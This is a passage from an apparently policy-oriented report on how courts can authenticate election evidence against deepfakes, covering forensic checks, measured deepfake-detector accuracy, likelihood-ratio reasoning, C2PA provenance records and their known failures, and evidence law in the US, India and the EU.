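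Resizing and heavy compression weaken the sensor pattern, and a phone's own software can imitate one. iPhones add artificial noise to the blurred background of portrait photos. According to *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025), this noise can produce a stronger match than the sensor's real pattern, so examiners have to mask it out first. Re-photographing is a more serious problem, because someone who displays a fake on a screen and photographs it gets a picture with real sensor noise, which an honest expert will match to a real camera.

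Lighting and geometry survive copying better because they are part of the scene. If there is one light source, straight lines drawn from points on shadows through the matching points on the objects should meet in one place. Parallel edges, such as the sides of a table, should also converge on a single point. If either check fails, somebody probably combined or generated the image. The checks need clear shadows or edges, which a photo from a dim polling station may not show, and a picture that passes may still be fake.

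Examiners can use the hum of the mains supply to check when an audio recording was made and whether it was cut. Electricity alternates at about 50 cycles a second in Kenya and India and 60 in the United States, but the exact rate varies slightly over time, in the same way across a whole grid. Many recordings pick up the hum. If a laboratory has kept a log of the grid, the examiner can match these variations to a date and time. A sudden jump in the hum may show where somebody cut the recording, and abrupt changes in background noise or echo can also reveal a splice. The match usually needs several minutes of sound, and phone networks and messaging apps often filter out the lowest frequencies, where the hum is. Re-recording adds a second hum from the later time. Looking for splices does not help to identify a fully synthetic clip, because it has none.

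To compare voices, an examiner measures features such as pitch, resonance and rhythm in the disputed recording and in known recordings of the alleged speaker, or uses software to compare the recordings. The comparison can still rule out a person whose voice is clearly different. But a close match, once good evidence of identity, is now much weaker evidence, because cloning software is designed to reproduce the same features. Poor phone audio weakens the evidence further, because more voices will fit the recording.

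These methods would reveal very little about the returning officer's forty-second clip. The file structure would point to a messaging app, any surviving hum would be too short to date, and the voice would match whether the officer spoke or a program did. If somebody produced the phone that made the recording, the examiner could compare an original file with others from the same phone and look for deleted drafts.

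### How well detectors work on real material

An automated detector is a neural network trained on labelled examples to separate genuine media from fakes. It scores each new file, and the user chooses the score above which to call a file fake. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing has an AUC of 50%.

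*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024. The AUC of leading open-source models was 45% to 50% lower than on earlier test collections, which suggests that laboratory scores were a poor guide to performance in practice. Commercial tools did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Those fakes are now two years old, and later tests are more current.

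In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos of political content from social media, mostly American, that journalists or fact-checkers had already examined. The best academic detectors reached an AUC of about 75% on images and 74% on video. Commercial tools did much better on images, and the best, Reality Defender, classified 93.5% correctly. On video, the three commercial tools were right 45% to 77% of the time. About 82% of the videos were fake, so a program that labelled every video fake would have been more accurate than all three. One tool, AI or Not, missed 17% of the fake videos, and its overall accuracy implies that it also labelled 19 of the 32 genuine videos fake.

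OpenAI's GPT-5, a general chatbot model, had the highest AUC on those videos (85%). Paid chatbots can search the web, which may have helped them recognise well-known fakes. Searching would not help with a clip that first appears with a petition.

Video generators have improved since. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made 2,420 fake videos with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, and added 271 real ones. Each is a silent five-second clip of one person speaking, for instance in an interview or an official statement. Nine detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, had AUCs of 76% to 94% on an older collection but only 44% to 70% on this one. When the researchers retrained the best detector on clips from one of the new generators, its AUC rose above 93% on three of the four commercial generators but remained at 70% on the fourth.

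A detector needs recent training data, and the data go out of date quickly. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) built a detector with an AUC above 99.8% on current fakes. The share it caught fell by more than 30% on fakes made with techniques from six months later.

Some companies respond by constantly retraining their detectors. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested a product of their own company, BitMind. A version frozen in April 2026 caught 92% of the fake images and 80% of the fake videos that contestants generated that June and July. The test included no genuine media, so it could not measure false alarms. The 2024 collection does include genuine media, and when Miyachi and Uys set the detector to flag only 1% of those genuine items, it caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos.

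Sharing and re-photographing make detection harder still. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, sent 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images two to six times through services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook. Of the 17 detectors they tested, 14 then caught fewer fakes, and one detector's catch rate fell by 97 percentage points. They also photographed the images on screens and scanned or photographed printouts of them, much as someone might photograph a printed result form. One detector that had caught 91% of the original fakes caught almost none of these copies. General-purpose vision models hold up better. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) used the same images and found that the best such model was about 72% accurate after either treatment, which means it still misjudged more than one image in four.

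Detectors do worst on audio, which is also the easiest kind of evidence to leak. Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, tested eight detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten recent voice-synthesis systems. The best had an equal error rate of 29%, meaning that when its threshold was set to make both kinds of error equally common, it missed 29% of fakes and flagged 29% of genuine speech. Most of the others were close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, played real and fake speech through loudspeakers and recorded it again, using 109 combinations of speaker and microphone. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) measured how neural codecs, which use AI to compress sound, affect detection.

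| What happened to the audio | Tested by | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played aloud and recorded again | Müller and colleagues | 4.7% | 18.2% |
| Saved as a compressed MP3 | Sharma and Wang | 26.7% | 48.4% |
| Compressed with a neural codec | *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* | 8.3% | 23.5% (average of seven codecs) |

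Different kinds of processing cause different errors. Re-recording helped only the forger, since the detector still recognised nearly 98% of the genuine speech but let many more fakes through. Compression can hurt an honest party by making genuine speech look synthetic, as *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) also found. Some of the figures also overstate how well the detectors work. Adding background noise seemed to improve the best detector in Sharma and Wang's test, but they added it only to the fakes, so the detector may have been responding to the noise.

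### Can judges and jurors tell for themselves?

People do not seem to do much better than the software. In a study by Shykula and colleagues, about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 76% of the real videos but only 52.6% of the *DF26* fakes. They did worst on clips that one freely available generator had made from a frame of real footage. They called 25% of these clips fake, compared with 24% of genuine videos, so they apparently could not tell the two apart. Shykula and colleagues also cite a review of 56 studies that found people close to chance at recognising AI-generated video.

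None of this research tested jurors or judges at work. A juror hears sound, can discuss a clip with eleven others and knows what the witnesses said about it, while the volunteers had only five seconds and no sound. Practice may also help. Li and colleagues showed images to 192 people, who did worse on images that had been re-sent or re-photographed but improved after seeing a few labelled examples. An expert could similarly play known clones of the officer's voice in court alongside known recordings of the officer.

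The extra context probably helps jurors more than the extra viewing time, because it lets them compare the clip with other evidence. A juror's confidence is a poor guide to whether a clip is real. *Deepfakes in Court* cites a 2021 study which found that people cannot detect deepfakes but think they can.

### What a flagged clip means

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips. These are invented figures, and generous ones compared with most of the results above. A judge who learns that this detector has flagged a clip might conclude that the clip is 90% likely to be fake. That would be right only if half of all the clips offered to courts were fake. For every 1,000 clips:

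| | If 2% are fake | If half are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips | 20 | 500 |
| Fake clips the detector flags | 18 | 450 |
| Genuine clips it flags | 98 | 50 |
| Chance that a flagged clip is fake | 15.5% | 90% |

If fakes are rare, most clips flagged as fake are genuine, because there are many more genuine clips to misclassify. Even if courts knew the share of fakes in election cases, it would not settle a particular dispute, since a leaked clip from an unknown source is more likely to be fake than security footage from a known camera. The judge has to weigh the source, the witnesses and the other records, most of which are outside the expert's field.

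For this reason an expert should report a likelihood ratio and leave the court to decide whether the clip is fake. The ratio is the probability of the finding if the clip is fake divided by its probability if the clip is genuine. In the example it is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. The judge estimates the odds of a fake from the other evidence and multiplies them by 9. Starting odds of 1 to 49, the 2% case, become 9 to 49, a probability of 15.5%. Even odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

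By the same arithmetic, some real detectors add little evidence. The best voice detector in Sharma and Wang's test caught about 71% of fakes and flagged 29% of genuine speech, so a flag multiplied the odds of a fake by about 2.5. After MP3 compression, a flag multiplied the odds by only 1.07, which made it almost useless as evidence. BitMind's detector, at its ordinary setting, caught 58% of the fake videos from 2024 and flagged 14% of the genuine ones, so a flag multiplied the odds by about 4 and the absence of a flag only halved them.

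Likelihood ratios also show why the phrase "no signs of manipulation", common in expert reports, can be uninformative. If a messaging app would have removed any signs, the examiner would expect to find none whether the clip was fake or genuine. The ratio is then 1 and the finding is neutral, although a judge may hear it as evidence that the clip is genuine.

Critics point out that a single likelihood ratio can suggest more precision than the expert has. In 2017 Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argued that the ratio depends on the expert's own modelling choices, so experts should also tell the court how much it changes under other reasonable choices. Judges can also misread a ratio of 9 as a 90% chance of fakery. An expert can reduce both problems by giving a range and working through an example with different starting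 odds.

A detector's "95% fake" label should not be treated as a probability unless tests on similar material have shown that about 95% of items with that score are fake. Miyachi and Uys found that their own model was badly overconfident on images that had been compressed, shrunk or otherwise altered.

### Professional standards and Rule 702

In its 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) recommends that experts compare at least two explanations and give the probability of the findings under each, not the probability of the explanations themselves. ENFSI also publishes manuals on authenticating images and audio.

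In the United States, the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) drafts guidance for practitioners by consensus, including *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025). SWGDE gives no warranty for its documents. NIST has reviewed existing standards and tools for synthetic content and runs evaluations in which developers test their software on the same material. INTERPOL's guideline on synthetic media covers checking metadata and hashes.

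None of these bodies certifies a detector for use in court. A laboratory can be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, but only for particular methods. A lawyer should therefore ask whether the accreditation covers the detector or only older methods of examining files and metadata.

An American judge applying Rule 702 would want to know the detector's error rates on material like the exhibit. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, judges can also consider whether others can test the method, whether the field accepts it, and what standards govern its use. Companies' advertised figures don't answer these questions well. Lin and colleagues noted that several companies claimed more than 98% accuracy, while four of the image tools the researchers tested scored below 65%. *Deepfakes in Court* predicted that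 detectors would be difficult to get admitted, after its own small test in which four well-known detectors missed between 71% and 99% of the fakes in two sets of 100 videos.

The makers of commercial detectors usually keep the code and training data secret, so the other side cannot examine them. They also update their products often, because a detector that isn't updated soon fails on new fakes. As a result, the version used on the exhibit may no longer exist by the hearing, and the published error rates may describe an older version. An expert should at least record the version and settings and save the raw scores.

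Better still, the expert can test the detector on recordings like the disputed one. For the returning officer's clip, the expert could collect 30 genuine recordings of the officer, make 30 clones of the same voice with several current programs, and send all 60 through the same messaging app. Suppose the detector then flagged 24 clones and six genuine recordings. A flag on the disputed clip would have a likelihood ratio of about 4. The sample is small, and the forger may have used a program that the expert did not try, but the result would be far more relevant than an error rate from studio recordings. It would also give the judge a specific test to examine under Rule 702.

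Kenyan and Indian evidence statutes let a court hear the opinion of a person specially skilled in a science, but they do not set out similar tests for the expert's method. Judges there would consider these weaknesses mainly when deciding how much weight to give the opinion.

### When experts disagree

Two competent examiners can honestly disagree about the same clip. One may have worked from the original file and the other from a copy sent through an app, or they may have used different reference recordings or set different thresholds for the same detector. Other disagreements arise because an examiner misread the evidence, as in Russell Ramsland's report on Antrim County.

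When experts disagree, a judge can ask each one to identify the file they examined by its hash, and to state which two explanations they compared and how probable the findings would be under each. Courts in England and Australia often have opposing experts write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree, and Australian judges pioneered questioning them side by side. A blind test on the 60 recordings would also help, because an expert who cannot tell the known clones from the known genuine recordings has no basis for a firm opinion on the disputed one.

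Detectors disagree with each other, as Maura Grossman's team found with its open-source tool. A majority vote does not fully solve this, because detectors trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Five that agree may provide little more evidence than one. For the same reason, an expert cannot multiply the detectors' likelihood ratios as though their results were independent.

### Whose expert, and who pays?

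Most experts in American election contests work for one of the parties to the case. This gives each side someone with a reason to look hard for faults in the other's evidence. But a party can consult several experts and call only the one who agrees with it, and a petitioner without money may have no expert.

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint an expert, whom every party may question, and in civil cases the judge can divide the cost among the parties. Kenya's Supreme Court also used neutral experts in 2017. A court's expert does not work for any of the parties, and judges find it easier to order a nervous election commission to open its equipment to a neutral person than to an opponent's consultant.

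When a court appoints its own expert, the judges may simply adopt that expert's opinion, and nobody may notice a mistake. In an election case it can also be hard to find an expert both sides accept, especially where the best laboratories belong to the police or the government. A reasonable compromise is for the court's expert to copy the evidence and run the tests while each party's expert watches and comments. The parties' experts then have less to do and cost less. However, even a neutral expert can do little with a degraded copy of a recording or document.

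Free software only partly makes up for one side having less money. *DeepFake-O-Meter v2.0* (2024) describes an open platform where anyone can run several detectors for images, video and audio. A petitioner could use it to decide whether to pay for an expert, but could prove little with the results.

Detectors are also less reliable for people whose languages and recording conditions are missing from the training data. In *AUDDT*, Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) tested one widely used voice detector, trained on English speech from a 2019 collection, on 31 audio collections. It was right more than 90% of the time on some standard English collections but 26% of the time on a Japanese one. The Japanese speech also came from outside a studio, so language may not be the only cause. The detector wrongly flagged 82% of genuine recordings as fake after software had reduced the noise in them.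 Only two of the speech collections were designed to cover different accents.

A voter might record an official speaking Kikuyu or Bhojpuri on a cheap phone, then clean up the sound so the judges can follow it. On these results, a detector could well misclassify the genuine clip as fake. An expert who relies on a detector should therefore have to show that it has been tested on that language and similar recordings. Otherwise the court should give the detector's output no weight.

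## Can signed provenance records hold up in court?

A provenance record is signed data that a device or program deliberately attaches to a file about what made the file and what has changed since. A court can rely on a valid record to show that nobody has altered the file since a particular device or program signed it, but the record cannot establish that the scene in front of the camera was real. Few items in an election case will have a provenance record, so courts also have to decide how to treat recordings without one.

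### How a C2PA record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Google, OpenAI and Sony, publishes the main open standard for signed provenance records. C2PA (2026) published version 2.3 of its technical specification in January, and its explainer for the later version 2.4 describes the same basic steps. Suppose an election observer photographs the result form on a polling-station door with a signing camera.

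1. The camera takes the picture and starts a record, which C2PA calls a manifest and presents to the public as Content Credentials.
2. The camera adds statements about the file, called assertions. These can cover the camera's model, the time and place, and whether the picture came from a lens or an AI model.
3. The camera computes a hash of the picture and puts it in the record, which ties the record to that one file.
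4. The camera lists the statements in a "claim" and signs it with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the device. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but nobody can use the public key to make one.
5. The camera attaches a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular signer.
6. An outside timestamping service signs the record together with the current time. A camera without a connection can get its timestamp later.
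7. If the observer crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second signed record that lists the change.
8. Anyone who receives the file can open it in a checking program, which recomputes the hash and tests the signature, certificate and timestamp.

The specification defines three results for a record, each stricter than the one before:

| Result | What the checking program has confirmed |
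|---|---|
| Well-Formed | The record follows the format rules |
| Valid | Nobody has altered the record since the signer signed it, and the certificate was in date and not revoked |
| Trusted | The certificate also traces back to an authority that the program recognises |

C2PA publishes separate lists of authorities for signers and timestamping services, and runs a conformance programme that covers both (C2PA, 2025). Checking programs previously used an interim list, which stopped accepting new certificates on 1 January 2026, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *trust lists*, but programs can still refer to it. Anyone running a checking program may also be able to add their own authorities. Two experts could therefore check the same photo and honestly report different results, so each should tell the court which program, version and list they used.

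### What a valid record proves

A Trusted result shows that a recognised signer's key signed this exact file with these statements attached, but not that the statements are true. C2PA acknowledges in its explainer that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is accurate.

Some of the statements in a signed record may not come from the signer. C2PA separates "created" assertions, which it attributes to the signer, from "gathered" ones, which it does not. If the observer typed the polling station's name into an app, the signature might protect that name from later changes without the signer vouching for it. An expert who reports that a record is valid should say whether each important detail was created or gathered.

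The list of edits may also be incomplete. If the observer crops the picture in a program that does not support the standard, and then opens it in one that does, the second program signs the cropped picture and the record may not mention the crop. C2PA treats the new signer as implicitly vouching for it. A crop can remove a stamp or a bystander, so a judge should not assume that a short list of edits is complete.

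Dates need similar care. A camera can add a "claimed time of signing", but this comes from a source C2PA does not treat as trusted, such as the camera's own clock. A trusted timestamp is better, but it proves only that the file existed by the stated time. Somebody could photograph ballot-stuffing at one election and get the timestamp at the next. To rule that out, the court also needs evidence of the earliest time the picture could have been taken.

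Apple's own system, which is separate from C2PA, records both the earliest and the latest time a picture could have been taken. Apple (2026) announced it in September as Apple Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro. *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains that the camera's sensor signs the raw picture data together with an earliest possible time, and a timestamp soon afterwards fixes the latest. Sam Gregory works for the human rights group WITNESS and had a briefing from Apple before the launch. If the owner asks for a viewable version, Apple's servers check the signed data, produce the picture and sign it. The phone then moves the original signed data to its deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the owner recovers it. An Indian petitioner has 45 days to file, so a lawyer should tell a witness with such a picture early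 on to keep the original data.

A record need not name the photographer. C2PA leaves human identity out of its core standard, and Apple puts the same signature on every Reference Image. This could help a clerk leak a picture of a falsified form anonymously. A court could confirm that nobody had altered the picture since a real camera signed it, without learning whose camera it was. It would still need other evidence of where the clerk took the picture.

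### Lost records

C2PA acknowledges that anyone can remove a record. Messaging apps often do so by accident when they compress a file and save it as a new one. As a partial remedy, C2PA lets a program find a stored copy of the record using either a watermark that the signer hides in the picture or a "fingerprint", a code that a service computes from the picture and that stays roughly the same when somebody resizes or compresses it.

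A fingerprint is useful for finding a record but dangerous as proof that a file matches it. It is designed to match near-duplicates too, including a result form on which somebody has changed one digit. A party could find the genuine form's record this way and present it with the altered form. The exact hash would not match the altered form, but it would not match an innocently compressed copy either, so the court should use the record to trace the original file and read the figures there.

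### A genuine camera and a false scene

A signing camera will sign a photo of a screen showing a fake. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a display, but the system covers only still images as of December 2026. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether Apple's fraud checks look for photographed screens.

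A depth check would probably do little to catch forged result forms, because a sheet of paper is as flat as a screen. A forger can print a form, fill in false figures by hand and photograph it. Every statement in the provenance record will then be true, because a real camera photographed a real piece of paper at the stated time. Only the ballots or the copies that rival agents hold would reveal the false figures.

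### The Nikon certificates

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera, through a service aimed mainly at media organisations and others who need trustworthy pictures. The photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode let him get a valid signature for a picture from a different, uncertified camera. Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September, eight days after the release.

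PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack then got his Z6III to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. He did this without stealing a key or forging a certificate, because the camera itself signed an image that its sensor had not captured.

Nikon suspended the service. About two weeks after confirming the fault, it told users that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued, and that the credentials on their existing pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". But a camera kept its certificate and could go on signing if its owner did not connect it to Nikon's online service. The available checking tools also did not look up whether a maker had revoked a certificate by default, so they still accepted the pug image. When Horshack turned that check on, the image failed.

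In those weeks, an expert acting in good faith could easily have misled an election court, because a standard tool would have reported a valid record for a fake. After the revocation, honest photographers also lost their proof, because a picture's record could not show whether its owner had exploited the fault. A timestamp normally lets a court accept a signature after the certificate has expired, but it could not help here because the cameras had the fault from the service's first day.

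Losing the record does not make a photo fake. The photographer can still testify that they took it, as with any other photo. An expert who relies on a record should check for revocation when writing the report and again just before the hearing.

### Stolen keys, compromised phones and quantum computers

A thief who copies a private key can sign anything with it until somebody notices and revokes the certificate, so phone makers keep keys in a protected chip. But a forger who controls the phone does not need to copy the key. David Buchanan (2026) showed this in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* by getting an Android phone to sign an AI-generated image as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the highest security rating in C2PA's conformance programme. YouTube also labelled a fake video of his as captured with a camera, until Google apparently removed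 the label.

When Buchanan published this in August 2026, the software needed to take control of many phones was freely available. He expects companies to eventually fix the faults it exploits, but argues that governments and phone-forensics firms can keep secret ways into phones. One party in an election case may have the government's support, so a court should ask who controlled the phone as well as whether the record is valid. A signed photo from a passer-by with no stake in the result deserves more trust than one from a candidate's technical team.

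Signatures are also secure only as long as nobody can break the mathematics behind them. C2PA's specification allows signatures based on RSA and elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could forge. C2PA's explainer lists support for ML-DSA, a newer US standard designed to resist such attacks, as future work.

### How a signed record would enter an American court

The simplest way to authenticate the observer's photo is to call the observer to testify. The signed record becomes important when nobody knows who took the photo or the photographer cannot testify. Rule 901(b)(9) then allows a party to authenticate an item by describing "a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result".

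Parties seldom use Rule 901(b)(9), at least in cases that lead to written opinions. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review, found 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed the rule. The party offering the evidence had relied on it in only two of them. More often, the judge mentioned it as a suitable method or the opponent complained that the other side had not used it. The evidence was admissible, or potentially so, in 12 of the 19 cases, and the essay's figures imply that these included the two in which the party had relied on the rule. None of the rulings that the essay describes involved a signed provenance record.

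Certificates could replace a live witness, with one under Rule 902(13) for the signing system and one under Rule 902(14) for the court's copy of the file. Two cases in the essay suggest that the certificate for the system must deal with accuracy directly:

- In *Magee v Noe* (2023), a federal court in Mississippi held that data on a UPS truck's movements did not authenticate itself, because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system that had collected it.
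- In *United States v Gogic* (2025), a federal court in New York declined to give blanket approval to spreadsheets of encrypted messages. The government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information.

A printout marked "Trusted" has the same gap. It shows that the signature matches the file and the signing certificate, but not that the camera model signs only what its sensor captures, which the Nikon failed to do. A useful certification would identify the camera and its software version, state whether the maker had revoked any signing certificates, and describe how the system was tested.

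Other judges require less. In *United States v Gafford* (2025), a federal appeal court accepted a witness's account of tracking missing mail with an Apple AirTag, although the witness did not know how the device worked internally. Daniel Capra has noted that the *Gogic* court arguably confused reliability with authenticity.

Statements in the record may also raise a hearsay objection. American courts generally do not treat a machine's own readings, such as a satellite position, as hearsay. But a caption the photographer typed is a person's out-of-court statement, so the opponent could object to its use as proof of which polling station the photo shows.

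Because the ordinary standard for authentication is low, a signed record will rarely decide whether a court admits a photo. The record would matter more under draft Rule 901(c), once the opponent had produced evidence of fabrication. It could also strengthen the evidence in an Arizona election contest, where the standard of proof is higher.

### India and the European Union

In India, a signed provenance record does not replace the section 63 certificate, but it could fill two gaps in the certificate's form with information on what made the recording and whether AI generated the content. The expert who signs Part B could attach the result of checking that record. The party would have to certify the original file, because a copy sent through a messaging app will probably have lost the record.

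Indian law also presumes that nobody has altered a "secure electronic record" since it became secure, unless the other side proves otherwise. To qualify, a record must be secured using procedures that the government prescribes, and a foreign camera maker's certificate probably does not meet them. An Indian election authority could meet them by using a certificate from a licensed Indian provider.

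The European Union has gone furthest in giving signed data legal effect. Its eIDAS Regulation of 2014 favours "qualified" services, which come from providers that a national supervisor has approved:

| Qualified service | Legal effect in the courts of EU member states |
|---|---|
| Electronic signature, which a person makes | Equivalent to a handwritten signature |
| Electronic seal, which an organisation makes | The court presumes that the data are intact and come from that organisation |
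| Electronic timestamp | The court presumes that the date and time are accurate and that the data are intact |

A court cannot refuse other signatures and timestamps merely because they are electronic or not qualified, but they do not get the EU presumptions. C2PA's lists of recognised authorities are separate from the EU's lists of qualified providers, so a signing camera's record gets the presumptions only if the provider of its seal or timestamp is also qualified.

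The opponent can rebut the presumption, but the evidential burden moves to them. In an election petition, this would help whoever got a qualified timestamp on the night, whether the election authority or a candidate's agent. The presumption does not extend to the truth of the content. If somebody puts a qualified timestamp on a voice clone, the court will correctly presume that the fake existed at that time. A truthful Indian certificate has the same limit.

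### Courts that have accepted secure-capture footage

Courts have already accepted recordings from phone apps that protect a file from the moment of capture. The best known is eyeWitness to Atrocities, an Android app that the International Bar Association launched in 2015 to document serious crimes. According to the association's *Ukrainian court cases rely on footage captured with the IBA-founded eyeWitness*, the app computes a hash when the user makes a photo, video or sound recording. When the user uploads the file, the system computes a second hash and compares the two. LexisNexis stores the file on a secure server, and the system records who opens it and when. This gives the court a chain of custody that does not depend on the person who made the recording.

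A court in the Democratic Republic of Congo was the first to admit eyeWitness footage. In 2018 it convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity, in a case that TRIAL International's *The smartphone app capturing the worst atrocities* identifies as Kamananga. The footage showed lawyers visiting a mass grave. According to *Mass atrocities?*, an article on the news site JusticeInfo, the full written judgment was not available, so it was impossible to know how the footage had contributed to the convictions.

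The International Bar Association also lists four cases in Kharkiv, Ukraine. In three, owners sought compensation for damage to commercial property. In the fourth, a taxpayer explained that it had filed late because bombing had destroyed its office and financial records. The association does not mention anyone alleging that the footage was fake, and bomb damage in Kharkiv would have been hard to deny. These cases show that courts will accept such footage, but not whether it would withstand a determined claim of fabrication. The association's president overstated the footage's reliability in describing it as evidence that "cannot be altered or challenged". An opponent can always dispute what a video shows, and an app may not detect that somebody has taken control of the phone it runs on.

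Election observers could still gain a lot from an app like this. It would send a copy of each recording on election night to a neutral organisation, which would keep it. Anyone who later accused an observer of fabricating a recording would have to argue that the observer did so before the result was known.

### The witness with an ordinary phone

The most serious objection to provenance records is that they could disadvantage people who don't have them. Signing cameras are still rare and expensive. Apple's feature is for the iPhone 18 Pro models, which start at $1,199 in the United States, and the owner has to turn it on. At launch, iPhone owners could not use it to take photos in the EU or China. Canon (2026) launched its system in May for news organisations using two of its cameras, at first in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The Apple, Canon and Sony systems are for photos, but the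 disputed evidence in an election case is often a video or sound recording from an ordinary phone.

C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, but adds that nobody should judge an item's trustworthiness purely on whether it has them. Courts should adopt the second statement as their rule. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of genuine clips reach court with their records intact and that no fakes have one. A record would then be missing from 100% of fakes and 98% of genuine clips, so its absence would multiply the odds of a fake by only 1.02. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, stays close to 1 as long as few genuine clips have records.

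A missing signature is much stronger evidence of a fake when the recording supposedly comes from a system that signs nearly everything. If an election commission's kits signed 95 of every 100 forms, the lack of a signature on an image supposedly from one of those kits would multiply the odds that it is fake by 20. The commission should then have to explain why the signature is missing and produce the paper form. A court can therefore draw a conclusion from a missing record only against a party whose equipment normally makes one.

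If officials sign their records and voters cannot, judges may come to see signed files as normal and a voter's shaky phone video as suspicious. They need to avoid this bias, because a signature protects a file only from changes made after signing and does not make the official's account of the count more honest than the voter's.

### Labels on AI output

Signing cameras mark recordings as they are made, and labelling laws require AI companies to mark what their systems generate. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply in August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market. It requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial, with some exceptions.

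India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. Services that let users create realistic synthetic audio or video must label it clearly and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or an identifier. Platforms must not let users remove that metadata or identifier. The largest social media platforms must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer.

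These laws do not change who has to prove what in an election petition. A mark is still useful evidence because it shows that an AI tool probably handled the file, but it does not show that the content is false. Apple plans to add SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google developed, to most images that users edit with its AI tools, so a genuine photo could carry the mark after someone removed a stranger from the background.

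A guilty official could even run a genuine recording through an AI program that marks its output, circulate the marked copy and cite the mark as proof of fabrication. The court should look for the earliest copy and check whether it has the mark too.

A missing mark is weak evidence that a recording is genuine. Forgers can use free software that adds no mark, and some will know how to remove one. If a judge accepted an unlabelled clip as genuine because the law requires AI output to be labelled, forgers who ignored the law would benefit.

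### What election bodies could sign

Election bodies are in a better position than voters to use signatures, because they choose their own equipment and know in advance what it will record. Brazil's voting machines already sign their result files, and the electoral authority's computers check the signature when they receive a file.

Kenya's kits could sign Form 34A in a similar way. Each kit would hold its own key and use it to sign the PDF of each form, and an outside service would add a timestamp as soon as the kit had a connection. The commission would publish all the public keys before the vote. C2PA's standard covers PDFs, and the commission could use its own certificates, because verification software can accept certificate authorities that are not on C2PA's list.

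Signed forms would have made several of the 2022 disputes easier to decide. The commission's officials believed that somebody had downloaded images from the website and changed the figures on 41 of them. If so, those exhibits would have failed the signature check. Timestamps would also have helped with the allegation that somebody had held back 11,000 forms to alter them. If a kit signed a form at 9 pm, nobody could have changed its figures before it appeared online the next morning without breaking the signature. Forms from stations without a network would have had later timestamps, leaving the allegation open for those stations. A signature would have shown that Jose Camargo's name was on one form when the kit made the PDF, but it would not have explained why.

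In 2017 the parties had two hours to view 40,883 scanned Forms 34A. A program could have checked that many digital signatures in that time, and the parties could then have concentrated on the forms that failed.

The commission would remain the weak point. A signature does not correct a false figure that a presiding officer has written on the paper, and an insider who controlled the kits could sign a replacement form. The replacement would carry a later outside timestamp, but this would expose it only if the court knew about the first version. The commission could ensure this by sending every party the forms' hashes on election night, and two signed versions of the same form would be powerful evidence of wrongdoing.

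Server logs could get the same protection. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard added support for plain text documents, so an ordinary log file can be signed. If Kenya's results server had signed its log every hour in 2017, with an outside timestamp, and sent the hash to the court's registrar, the experts could have identified the source of the logs on the commission's hard disk and detected later changes. An administrator could still have entered false data at the time or switched off the logging, but switching it off would have left an obvious gap in the hourly series.

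Version 2.3 also covers live video, and one of its methods attaches a signed record to each segment of a broadcast. If Indian officials signed polling-station video in this way, a court could check a single disputed hour without the whole day's file. If officials then deleted the original under the 45-day limit, a candidate who had lawfully obtained a signed copy could still prove that it was unaltered, as long as nobody had compressed it or removed the records. A signature would not have corrected Rudy Giuliani's false description of the State Farm Arena video, because that footage was genuine.

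Kenya's commission has not yet finished buying its system for the August 2027 election, so it could still ask bidders for signing kits. It should also decide in advance what happens when a kit fails to sign. If the paper form and the ballots agree, an unsigned image should not be grounds for discarding the polling station's votes.

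## What can a court do before its deadline runs out?

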